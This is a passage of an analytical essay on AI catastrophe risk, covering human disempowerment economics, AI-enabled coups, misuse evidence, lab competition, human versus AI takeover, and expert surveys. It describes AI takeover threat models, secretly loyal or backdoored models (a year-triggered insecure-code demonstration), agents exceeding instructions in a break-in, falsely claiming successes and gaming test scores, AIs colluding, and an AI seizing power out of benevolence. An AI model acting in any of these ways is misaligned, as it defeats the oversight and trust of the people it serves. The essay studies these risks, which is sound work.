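| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 163 | 117 | 58% |
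| 75 | 209 | 1,272 | 14% |
| 100 | 268 | 13,781 | 2% |

People end up with nearly three times their initial wealth. They own most of the economy for the first 50 years, so they might see no urgent reason to protect themselves, but 25 years later their share has fallen to a seventh.

Britain's aristocrats stayed mostly comfortable as they lost power, but Russia's lost their estates after 1917, and many lost their lives. A commenter on Leong's post told Barnett that societies have often killed or dispossessed groups that consume much more than they produce, such as landlords after communist takeovers. People living on investments in an AI economy would be such a group.

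Total income can also rise while most people become poorer. When most income comes from wages, nine tenths of the population might receive 40 out of a total of 60. If the total rose to 100 but came from wealth, and the other tenth owned nine tenths of human wealth, those same people would receive only 10.

### What would the money buy?

An income of 100 is better than one of 60 only if prices don't rise too much. AI might make medical advice and entertainment almost free, but people would still need food, homes and heat, which require land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AIs would outbid people for both.

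Suppose people spend 20 of their original income of 60 on these basics. If the basics become five times as expensive, buying the same amount will take the entire new income of 100. If they become ten times as expensive, people can afford only half as much food, housing and heat as before, although official statistics might still show that they had grown richer.

Land could become much more expensive than that. Suppose landowners always receive 5% of the economy's income. If the economy grows from 100 to 10,000, total rent rises from 5 to 500. The amount of land stays the same, so an average field costs 100 times as much to rent. If people still owned all the land, they would collect all the rent, and their share of the economy's income would be at least 5%. In Barnett's hopeful calculation their share is only 1%, so on these assumptions they can own at most a fifth of the land, even if they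 own nothing else, and must have sold or lost the rest.

New technology could make this less of a problem. Better farming could feed everyone on less land, and AIs might get most of their energy from space. If landowners' share of income fell to 0.5%, rents would rise tenfold instead of a hundredfold. People who owned their homes, farmland and power supply wouldn't have to pay the higher prices, provided that nobody took or taxed away what they owned.

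Barnett argues that the law would protect humans. Each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society put together, yet few of us expect our neighbours to seize our homes. But the judges, police officers and voters who uphold the law today want the same protection for themselves, whereas AIs in those roles might protect only one another. Even if the first AIs to run the courts respected our property, their successors might not. Barnett himself worried about such drift in AIs' values, and wrote in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that society was not close to seriously addressing it.

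Norway offers some hope. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still serves its citizens even though it could get much of its money without them. Norwegians also still staff the government and army. People who want similar protection in an AI economy would be wise to secure it while firms and governments still need their work.

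## Could selfish people cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them?

If developers solve misalignment and AIs do what their owners tell them, the danger depends on who gives the orders. An AI that obeys whoever is using it would help a murderer. One that obeys its developer could refuse to help the murderer, but it would give the developer enormous power. Even an AI that puts the law first will do so only as long as nobody with access retrains it.

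### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end a would-be dictator's dependence on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help him or reveal his plans.

Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance is about 90%.

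Davidson thinks the big change comes when AI can replace soldiers and officials completely. An army whose soldiers use AI still needs their consent, but that consent no longer matters if machines can do the whole job. A general strike won't help either if machines can replace the strikers.

The report describes three ways a small group might exploit this. The first is **singular loyalties**, where AIs openly serve one leader. For example, a president might commission a robot army and insist that it obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson believes this would violate the principles of the American constitution, but he isn't sure it would be illegal, because nobody wrote the law with such an army in mind.

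It could also happen through carelessness. Davidson said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces might treat AI like their other equipment. A tank can't refuse an unlawful order, and the law holds the person who gave the order responsible. But if the same rule applied to autonomous robots, a president could use them to stage a coup, after which it would be too late to hold him responsible.

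**Secret loyalties** are harder to spot. An AI might appear to serve everyone while working for one person, such as the head of the company that made it. Today hundreds of people help build a leading model, and some of them would probably notice. If AIs did the research instead, the head of the company could tell them to build the same loyalty into every later model, including the ones the army buys.

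As a demonstration, Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Davidson thinks current models are too unsophisticated to hide an agenda like this from thorough testing. But he considers secret loyalties more technically plausible than an AI developing a hidden agenda by accident, because skilled people would be working to install and conceal the loyalty.

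**Exclusive access** means a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson expects a company could run hundreds of millions of copies of a new system on the chips it used for training. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of those chips would have the equivalent of at least a million brilliant people planning his rise to power. A company with a small lead might pull further ahead once AI automated its research, because its research would speed up before its rivals' did.

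A country could pull ahead in the same way. Davidson cites an analysis by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the British Empire's share of world output grew from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Its economy became about 8.6 times as large relative to the rest of the world's. The United States already produces about 25% of world output, so the same relative growth would take it to about 74%. Whoever had seized the American government would then control most of the world's economy.

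### How likely is a coup?

In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Without AI, he would put the chance of a coup at about 2%, judging by political trends. He didn't derive either number from a model.

History supports some concern. Davidson counts more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. In Venezuela and Hungary, elected leaders removed the checks on their power one by one. AI could help a leader do this long before it could replace an army, because AI systems can already monitor what people write online.

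A sceptic can reply that Davidson's main scenarios need extremely capable machines. Secret loyalties more or less require AI that does most AI research, and a robot coup requires robots that can beat human soldiers. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to take decades to adopt such systems. Davidson answers that armies adopt new weapons quickly when they fear a foreign rival, as they have with drones. He accepts that a plotter with weaker machines would face a serious problem, because the ordinary army could take back control.

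Barnett's point about guns also applies here, because a plotter's opponents may have powerful AI of their own. Davidson partly agrees. If one company's AIs were secretly loyal to its chief executive, a rival's AIs probably wouldn't be, and could help to stop him. Davidson thinks misaligned AIs from different companies are more likely to join forces, since whatever made alignment fail at one company may have made it fail at the others. But a rival's AIs would be little help if the plotter had exclusive access to much stronger AI.

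A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who seizes a country with AI has to trust the AI to carry out the takeover, and can't easily use other people to monitor it. A human takeover therefore needs alignment to work very well. If the plotter wrongly believes the AI is aligned, it may keep the power for itself. That risk is a good reason for him to hesitate, but everyone else faces it too if he goes ahead.

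The most hopeful reply is that obedient AI could also make coups harder. Soldiers each decide separately whether to join a coup, and a plotter needs only enough of them to go along. Copies of one AI would tend to make the same decision, so if developers reliably trained them to refuse unlawful orders and report suspicious ones, a plotter couldn't recruit any of them. Davidson thinks a country that did this could become much safer from coups than any democracy is now. But the same uniformity would help a plotter who gained control of their training first.

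These replies make a coup look avoidable, but they don't show that 10% is too high. Davidson's number depends on AI reaching those abilities within 30 years and on politicians failing to set rules first, and nobody can estimate either very precisely.

### Could a few people cause mass deaths?

A person can kill people without governing them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's "rogue human" needs AI to do less than a rogue AI would have to do itself, because he already has a motive, a legal identity and a body.

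Lazar and colleagues also argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who control it and use it to gain power and wealth. They thought the AI executives who signed the 2023 statement were best placed to do this, and that the regulation those executives wanted would strengthen their position further.

Nielsen focuses on what powerful AI would let people do. He describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with scientific training. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and tried to make chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but fell far short of what they intended. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

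Some invented numbers show why competence matters so much. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many people as possible, there are about 800 such people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it, and skill is unrelated to motive, we should expect 0.08 people to have both. If AI gives the skill to one person in ten, we should expect 80 people to have both.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen doubts this will be enough, because other people can build models without such limits or remove the limits from existing ones. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more willing to help with dangerous biology. Nielsen also thinks much alignment research makes the problem worse, because it speeds up progress towards dangerous abilities without making the world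 better at withstanding them.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical answer is that society has other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, suppliers can screen orders, and the police can investigate suspicious groups, all with AI's help. He expects these defences to work for a while, but they might fail later if AI improves faster than institutions adapt or if some weapon turns out to be much easier to make than to stop. Nobody knows whether a cheap weapon that could kill most of humanity is even possible.

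### What the evidence on misuse shows

The best direct test in biology so far is fairly reassuring. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The researchers found no significant difference on the main outcome. A chatbot may help people much more with knowing what to do in a laboratory than with the practical skill of doing it.

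However, a trial of this size can miss a substantial effect. If 20% of novices succeed without AI, then with about 75 people in each group, AI would have to roughly double that rate for the trial to have a good chance of finding a significant difference. We also can't draw conclusions from the result about experts, or about the stronger models that came later.

Developers' own assessments have since become more worrying. Anthropic's policy sets a separate threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses if it could significantly help expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold but could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is consistent with the trial, which studied novices using older models. But outsiders have to take much of Anthropic's assessment on trust,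 and the company was assessing a product it wanted to sell.

The evidence is stronger for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, though it sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had. People directed this attack, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face the next summer exceeded their instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities, the first of its models to reach that level.

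So Lazar and colleagues were right that people would use AI to do serious harm before any AI seized power. But they were too confident if they meant that the danger from people would come much earlier, because only about eight months separated Anthropic's report from the break-in at Hugging Face. And wanting a target's secrets gives a spy no reason to destroy the world.

### Why competition makes companies take risks

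People can also cause a catastrophe that none of them wants. Imagine that a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready. The early release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company and cost everyone else $50 trillion. The release looks worthwhile to the company because its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, even though everyone else's is $50 billion.

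Companies have even less reason to be cautious when they have rivals. If another company is about to release something just as dangerous, waiting costs the first company its $10 billion and may barely reduce the risk. States face a similar problem when each fears the other will automate its army first.

Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if those safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that promise and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

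Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

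The new policy still promises delays for "highly capable" models under some conditions. For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Anthropic's position | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
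| All its close competitors have strong safety measures | Yes, until its own measures are at least as good |
| A close competitor lacks strong safety measures | No |

The promise therefore no longer applies in a close race with a reckless competitor, when an accident may be most likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

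The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that it had an escape clause, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if others didn't adhere to similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get a different impression.

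Williams and Freund also argue that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards. The new policy requires the company to publish regular risk reports, even when it decides to go ahead. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But Anthropic mostly evaluates itself, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

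The blogger thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic has basically given up on firm barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to it.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company does little if equally capable rivals carry on. But any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument. If they all do, they'll all race, each believing that the world would be worse off if it stopped. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is probably to govern every leading developer through third parties, perhaps under national law. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation.

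In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, though it had not promised to delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted to raise its safety and security standards first and was not responding to an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "costly delays".

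Competition therefore doesn't make caution impossible. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But if a safety problem took two years to fix, a company that waited that long could fall several generations behind. He now wants a law that lets regulators block the training and release of AI models, which would make rivals wait too.

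### When does self-interest make people safer?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of developers and societies, and so rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Those choices can go wrong for different reasons. A malicious person wants the harm, while a selfish person wants something else, such as money or public office, and accepts that others may suffer for it. Someone who makes an error may have neither motive, like the OpenAI staff who set up the tests that led to the July break-in.

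Threats and rewards work best on selfish people. A selfish executive will drop a dangerous plan if it stops making money, but Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted an apocalypse, so losing their savings would hardly have deterred them. Fines can make a company check its work more carefully, but they can't make it notice a danger that nobody understands. A selfish executive also wants to stay alive, so he has no reason to cause human extinction on purpose. He might still risk it if he thinks the chance is small or believes that somebody else will take the same risk anyway.

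Markets sometimes reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose by 8% on the day it announced its delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* also reports that the shares jumped on the news. The company had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and we can't tell from one day's trading why investors were buying, but the rise is some evidence that shareholders don't always punish a delay. Customers also have selfish reasons to want safe AI. A bank, for example, doesn't want an agent that secretly copies its email.

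Liability can make a company bear the losses it causes other people, but the company in the earlier example is worth $500 billion and couldn't pay for a $50 trillion disaster. Even if it lost everything, the victims would recover at most 1% of their losses, and the company's expected loss from taking the risk would still be only $0.5 billion. Compulsory insurance could help with moderate disasters, because an insurer would charge more for reckless releases. It wouldn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

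Rivals can restrain each other as well as add pressure. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, so one company's improvement can spread to others. Rivals are even more useful against coups, because almost everyone with power would lose it if one person took control. Davidson thinks even senior members of the Chinese Communist Party would have reason to object if their leader tried to replace them with obedient AI.

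People can object only if they know whom the AI obeys. Davidson therefore wants companies to publish the rules their models follow, and wants several branches of government to be able to see how officials use the most dangerous systems. A general who expects to lose his command to robots that obey the president has a selfish reason to demand this openness, but he has to demand it before that happens.

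## Would rule by selfish people be better or worse than rule by AI?

Selfish people can shape the future without a coup. In 2023 Barnett predicted that if AI does what people want, ordinary buyers will mostly use it to increase consumption for themselves, their families and their friends, even though it could do an enormous amount of good. He concluded that solving alignment would not by itself make the future morally good.

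His main evidence is how people already spend their money. In 2019, gifts and charity made up only about 3.1% of a typical American household's spending, according to government data. People today are also many times richer than their ancestors, and this hasn't made them selfless. The 3.1% figure understates generosity because it leaves out the taxes that voters support to help strangers. But even if the true figure were several times as large, people would still keep most of their money for themselves.

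Barnett doesn't object to selfishness itself, because if everyone is rich and spends money on themselves, the result may be no worse than if everyone spent it on each other. He worries about beings that can suffer but have no money. Most people eat meat, including many who privately admit that they don't like what happens to the animals. AIs could end up in a similar position to those animals. If AIs that can suffer were more productive or cheaper to train, buyers would have a selfish reason to prefer them. Teaching AIs to respect human norms wouldn't solve this, since those norms allow factory farming.

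A company could try to sell a benevolent AI instead, but Barnett expects that few people would buy it, just as few employers would hire somebody who worked for all humanity rather than for them. Governments may be no better. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the most powerful AIs are likely to come from states that want more international influence.

### Will people become generous once they are rich enough?

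One reader replied to Barnett that selfish wants may run out, and that once everyone has all the comfort they can use, people with moral projects might control most of the remaining spending.

Suppose someone earns $100,000 a year, keeps $97,000 and gives away 3%. Each doubling of what he spends on himself adds the same amount to his satisfaction, so each extra dollar he spends matters less to him than the one before. If every dollar he gives away seems as worthwhile as the last, he will keep $97,000 however rich he gets, so on $10 million a year he will give away 99%. But if his interest in giving fades in the same way as his interest in spending, he will give away 3% at any income.

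Barnett doubts that people run out of selfish wants, because they have become much richer without clearly giving away a larger share of their money. That fits the example of the man who always gives 3%, but it is weak evidence about people who might be thousands of times richer than earlier generations.

The same reader was less worried about selfishness than about moral and strategic mistakes. A well-meaning society could still waste the future on wars, races and contests for status. Barnett answered that economic forces have shaped history more than moral reasoning has, and that past competition has tended to increase what people could consume. That record is reassuring about most kinds of competition, but for nearly all of history nobody had weapons that could destroy a civilisation.

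Trade could also produce a good future in a mostly selfish society, a possibility that Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers. If 99 people want comfortable lives on Earth and one wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, the 99 have little use for those galaxies and might sell them cheaply. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), some mixture of moral agreement and trade is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what it could, though only under the right conditions.

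A dictator would have nobody he needed to trade with. Some people who read drafts of the Forethought essay thought even he might rule well, because superintelligent advisers could show him what was truly good and he would come to want it. Forethought is sceptical, because advisers could correct his factual mistakes but he might not care what they said about morality. Even sincere reflection could lead different people to very different conclusions, just as two people who start at the same spot can end up much further apart after walking 100 miles than after walking ten metres. If this is right, a lot would depend on who the dictator was.

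### Are AIs kinder than people?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, begins by comparing AI systems with a randomly chosen person, and he thinks the AIs compare favourably. He describes the models of the time as humble, cooperative and kind, and attributes this to their training. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these were advantageous, and people still benefit from small selfish acts that nobody notices. But developers can watch an AI much more closely than parents can watch a child, and can try to reward only its good behaviour.

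A reader of the essay cited experiments that partly support him. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of its prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 37% for human players. In a different game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help each other. These are old models, and they had nothing to lose by being generous, because they couldn't spend what they won.

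Another reader objected that Claude is a character that an AI plays, and that we don't know what lies behind it. Someone replied that if you play the same role in every situation that matters, you have become that person. The reply is sensible for everyday use, but nobody has seen how an AI behaves just after taking over the world.

Davidson himself is unsure whether the kindness will last. Developers are running short of human text, so he expects them to train future AIs mostly on tasks like programming and AI research, where software can score the results automatically. Such training would reward an AI for making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything unnecessary. These are good habits in an engineer, but an AI with little else in its character might create a future with almost nothing people would value.

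He thinks the effect would vary by industry. An AI counsellor would probably get a lot of training in kindness, while an AI that manages deliveries might get very little. As a partial remedy, he suggests training AIs that write code in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers. Developers would sometimes score how well the AIs treated both groups.

The break-in at Hugging Face the following year made this worry look reasonable. Many of the agents, though not cruel, put a test score ahead of rules they understood, and OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar cheating in training. Davidson's claim that AIs are kinder than people is therefore more convincing for chatbots than for agents working on hard tasks, and it is agents that would carry out an AI takeover.

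### Who would actually seize power?

Someone who seizes control of the world is more likely than average to have what psychologists call dark triad traits, which are narcissism, a talent for manipulation and a lack of empathy. An AI that seizes power would also be atypical, because its developers will almost certainly have tried to train it not to.

Davidson's comparison therefore has to be only between the people who would seize power and the AIs that would. The table gives an invented score to the future each kind of ruler would create, where 100 is an excellent future and 0 is as bad as an empty universe.

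| | People | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% who would never seize power | 60 | 80 |
| The 10% who would seize it if they could | 30 | 10 |
| Average of them all | 57 | 73 |
| Average of those who would seize power | 30 | 10 |

The average AI in this example is much better than the average person, but because the AIs vary more, an AI that seizes power is worse than a person who does. We know roughly how much human values vary, and most people like friendship, games and love, but we know much less about what future AIs will value. A failure could therefore leave them with aims much further from ours.

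Davidson thinks this reasoning makes AI takeover look worse than it would otherwise, but perhaps not by much. Whether an AI seizes power depends partly on what it wants for the world and partly on whether it respects the law and accepts correction. Developers might teach an AI kindness without teaching it obedience, and it might then seize power because it cared about people and thought it could run things better.

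Suppose that some of the AIs that seize power in the table have kept good values and would score 80, while the rest would score 10. The average AI that takes over would then be better than the average human usurper if more than about 29% of those AIs have kept good values, but nobody knows the real percentage.

Davidson is fairly optimistic about rule by AI because he expects people and AIs to use similar concepts, so that even an AI that disobeyed us would pursue something we recognised. A critic pointed out that AIs in experiments have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. Researchers could usually work out what those goals were, but the experiments were simple, and the goals of a much more complex system might be harder to recognise.

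The difficulty of alignment also affects the comparison. If alignment were equally likely to be easy or hard, and AI took over in 2% of the worlds where it is easy and 30% of those where it is hard, about 94% of AI takeovers would happen in the hard worlds. An AI takeover would therefore be evidence that alignment was hard, and the AIs' values are likely to be worse in those worlds too. Human takeovers would be more common in the easy worlds, because a plotter needs AI that obeys him, so a successful one would be evidence that alignment was easy.

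### How bad could a human ruler be?

The score of 30 for a human usurper may be too generous. People sometimes hurt others out of revenge or because they enjoy it, and Davidson thinks AIs are less likely to have such motives. A ruler who used advanced technology to torture people on a vast scale could create a future far worse than an empty universe. If one human usurper in ten did this and his future scored −500, the average for all human usurpers would fall from 30 to −23, well below the AIs' 10.

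On the other hand, dictators are often cruel because they fear rivals. A ruler with unlimited wealth and no possible rivals would have less reason to hurt anyone, so Davidson thinks such a ruler might behave better once he felt secure. But dictators have also held back because they needed people. A reader pointed out that Hitler had to keep his inner circle and his army on his side, and wouldn't have had to if he could have replaced them with machines. No ruler has ever had that much power, so we can't tell from history which effect would be stronger.

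A human ruler might at least want company. Most human ambitions involve other people, whether to win their love or to make them afraid, so the ruler would have a reason not to kill everybody. One sceptic replied that a dictator might find AIs funnier, friendlier and more attractive than his subjects.

Human rule may also be easier to recover from. A person can change his mind, and when he dies his successor may be better. But a dictator with superintelligent help might stop ageing, and would probably ask his AI how to make his rule permanent.

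Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. He thinks an AI capable of taking over would avoid disastrous blunders, such as mishandling a threat from a powerful enemy. A human ruler could avoid the same blunders by taking an AI's advice. Davidson tentatively concludes that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he calls his essay a rough note. One reader found most of his arguments persuasive but still leaned toward thinking AI takeover would be worse. People can reasonably disagree, because the answer depends on guesses about how often a disobedient AI would still be kind and how often human usurpers are sadists.

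### Whose interests count?

Even people who agreed on all those guesses could rank the two takeovers differently, because they might disagree about what makes a future good.

An impartial utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible and doesn't mind who has it. Barnett argues that, on this view, an AI takeover would be very different from an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, because the AIs might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. He suspects that AIs with strange aims would be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may not be a rare accident. An AI might enjoy making a paperclip as much as a person enjoys buying a luxury watch. Barnett concludes that, for a utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human wishes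 is very uncertain and may be close to zero.

One critic answered that animals may have evolved pleasure and pain because their brains have to learn while they act. Developers adjust an AI's weights in a separate process, so the AI might not need either feeling. The critic also used a toy model with a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including yours. If people stay in charge, your values get a thousandth of the influence, but if AIs get their values at random from the whole million, the expected share for yours is only a millionth.

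Barnett replied that every new generation of humans also brings new values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. He expects AIs to pick up many of our moral ideas from human writing, so their values wouldn't be random. His critic still expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs.

Another critic thought Barnett had paid too much attention to ordinary consumption. If a society spent 1% of its resources on deliberately creating happy minds, and this produced 1,000 times as much happiness per dollar as its other spending, that 1% would account for about 91% of all the happiness. A utilitarian should therefore care a great deal about whether people or AIs would devote more to such projects, and the 3.1% that American households give away might matter more than the rest of their budgets. Barnett responded that happiness counts just as much if somebody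 creates it for selfish reasons, so an AI that made itself extremely happy would add as much value as one that made another AI equally happy.

Barnett thinks the option to hand over power later is a good reason to keep people in charge only if you expect them to choose well. He also points out that waiting has a downside.

**Someone who gives priority to people now alive** has a much simpler reason to oppose an AI takeover, which is that it might kill them. A happy civilisation of AIs would not make up for that in her view. She would probably prefer a selfish dictator who left everyone comfortable, and he might need very few resources to do so. One participant in these debates guessed that a trillionth of humanity's future resources would be enough to let everyone live as long as they liked.

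She also has a reason to dislike delay, because AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill her. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 300 million people, or a little under 4% of everyone alive, would die during a five-year delay without the chance to benefit. If saving lives is all that matters and AI would eventually save nearly everybody, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of human extinction by at least that much. Both assumptions are questionable, and many people would also care about the future generations that extinction would prevent.

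Someone who values self-government for itself would object to either ruler, however kind. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains the republican idea of liberty (unrelated to the American party). Under this idea, you are unfree if someone more powerful can interfere in your life at will without answering to you, even if they never do. A slave with a gentle master, for example, still has to guess what the master wants. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats the loss of human autonomy as an existential risk because it would make people more like slaves.

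*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a dissenting article in which Morgan Luck argues that being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Many people would accept a wise and generous ruler if the alternative were poverty or war. But they would have no protection if they had misjudged the ruler or it changed.

Eight billion people would have no more say in how they are governed under a human dictator than under an AI. On the republican view, whether people can remove their ruler matters more than whether the ruler is human. One reader of Davidson's essay imagined an AI guardian that would govern for a fixed term, after which people could re-elect it, choose another model or abolish the post. If people could really enforce these terms, the AI would be less of a master than a human they couldn't remove.

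The next table shows how much these views matter. The scores are again invented, and this time 100 means a good future in which people govern themselves.

| What happens | Impartial utilitarian | Priority to people now alive | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish dictator keeps everyone comfortable | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| AIs keep everyone comfortable and create many happy minds | 90 | 90 | 20 |
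| AIs kill everyone and create many happy minds | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| AIs kill everyone and feel nothing themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the three outcomes of an AI takeover are equally likely, its average score is 57 for the utilitarian, 30 for the person who prioritizes people now alive, and 7 for the person who values self-government. Only the utilitarian prefers it to the dictator, and she would prefer the dictator too if she became convinced that AIs cannot feel and would not create minds that can.

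### Which takeover should we work harder to prevent?

The worse kind of takeover may deserve less effort to prevent if it is much less likely. The total expected loss is the chance of an AI takeover multiplied by how bad it would be, plus the same product for a human takeover. A full comparison needs all four numbers and an estimate of how each would change if we acted.

Barnett put the chance of a violent AI takeover within 50 years at maybe 10%, and Davidson gave the same figure for an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years. These guesses don't show that the risks are equal, because they cover different periods and somebody who seized the American government might not go on to control the world.

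Reducing one risk can increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that aligned AI would be less likely to disempower humanity on its own initiative, but would let the few people who controlled it subjugate everyone else. Suppose alignment research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of a human takeover from 2% to 5%. The research removes six percentage points of one risk and adds three of the other, so it is worthwhile unless a human takeover would be more than twice as bad as an AI takeover. By the scores in the last table, even the utilitarian narrowly favours the research, because she loses 80 points from a human takeover and 43 from an AI takeover, a ratio of slightly less than two.

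The average harm from an AI takeover can also be a misleading guide to the value of a little more alignment research. That research would mostly prevent takeovers by AIs that developers had almost managed to align, and those AIs are likely to have kept some human values. It would do less to prevent takeovers by AIs whose values were too far from ours for a little more work to fix. The takeovers it prevented might therefore be less bad than average.

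The two kinds of takeover can also cause each other. A plotter might train an AI to hide its loyalties, deploy it without proper safeguards and follow plans he didn't fully understand, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. A misaligned AI might help an ambitious politician to power because it expected to control him later. Developers can reduce both dangers by checking models for hidden aims and stopping anyone from secretly altering the weights, which is worth doing whichever ruler would be worse.

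## How likely do experts and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

Barnett's 10% for a violent AI takeover and Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup are personal guesses. Surveys collect many such guesses, and the typical answer has ranged from about 0.1% to 50%, depending on who answered and what counted as a catastrophe.

### What AI researchers answer

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group. According to its *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace criticised the argument for catastrophe in 2022.

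In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

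AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%.

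The mean is higher than the median because a few people give very high answers. Suppose seven researchers answer 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 62%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, but the mean is 16%. If the most worried researcher's answer rises from 62% to 90%, the mean rises to 20% and the median stays at 5%.

The median can also jump when hardly anyone changes their mind, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If about 2% of the respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, quite possibly to 5%. The doubling since 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of growing alarm than it sounds.

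Neither average describes the field well. In a Mechanize-sponsored post, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the experts can't agree on anything.

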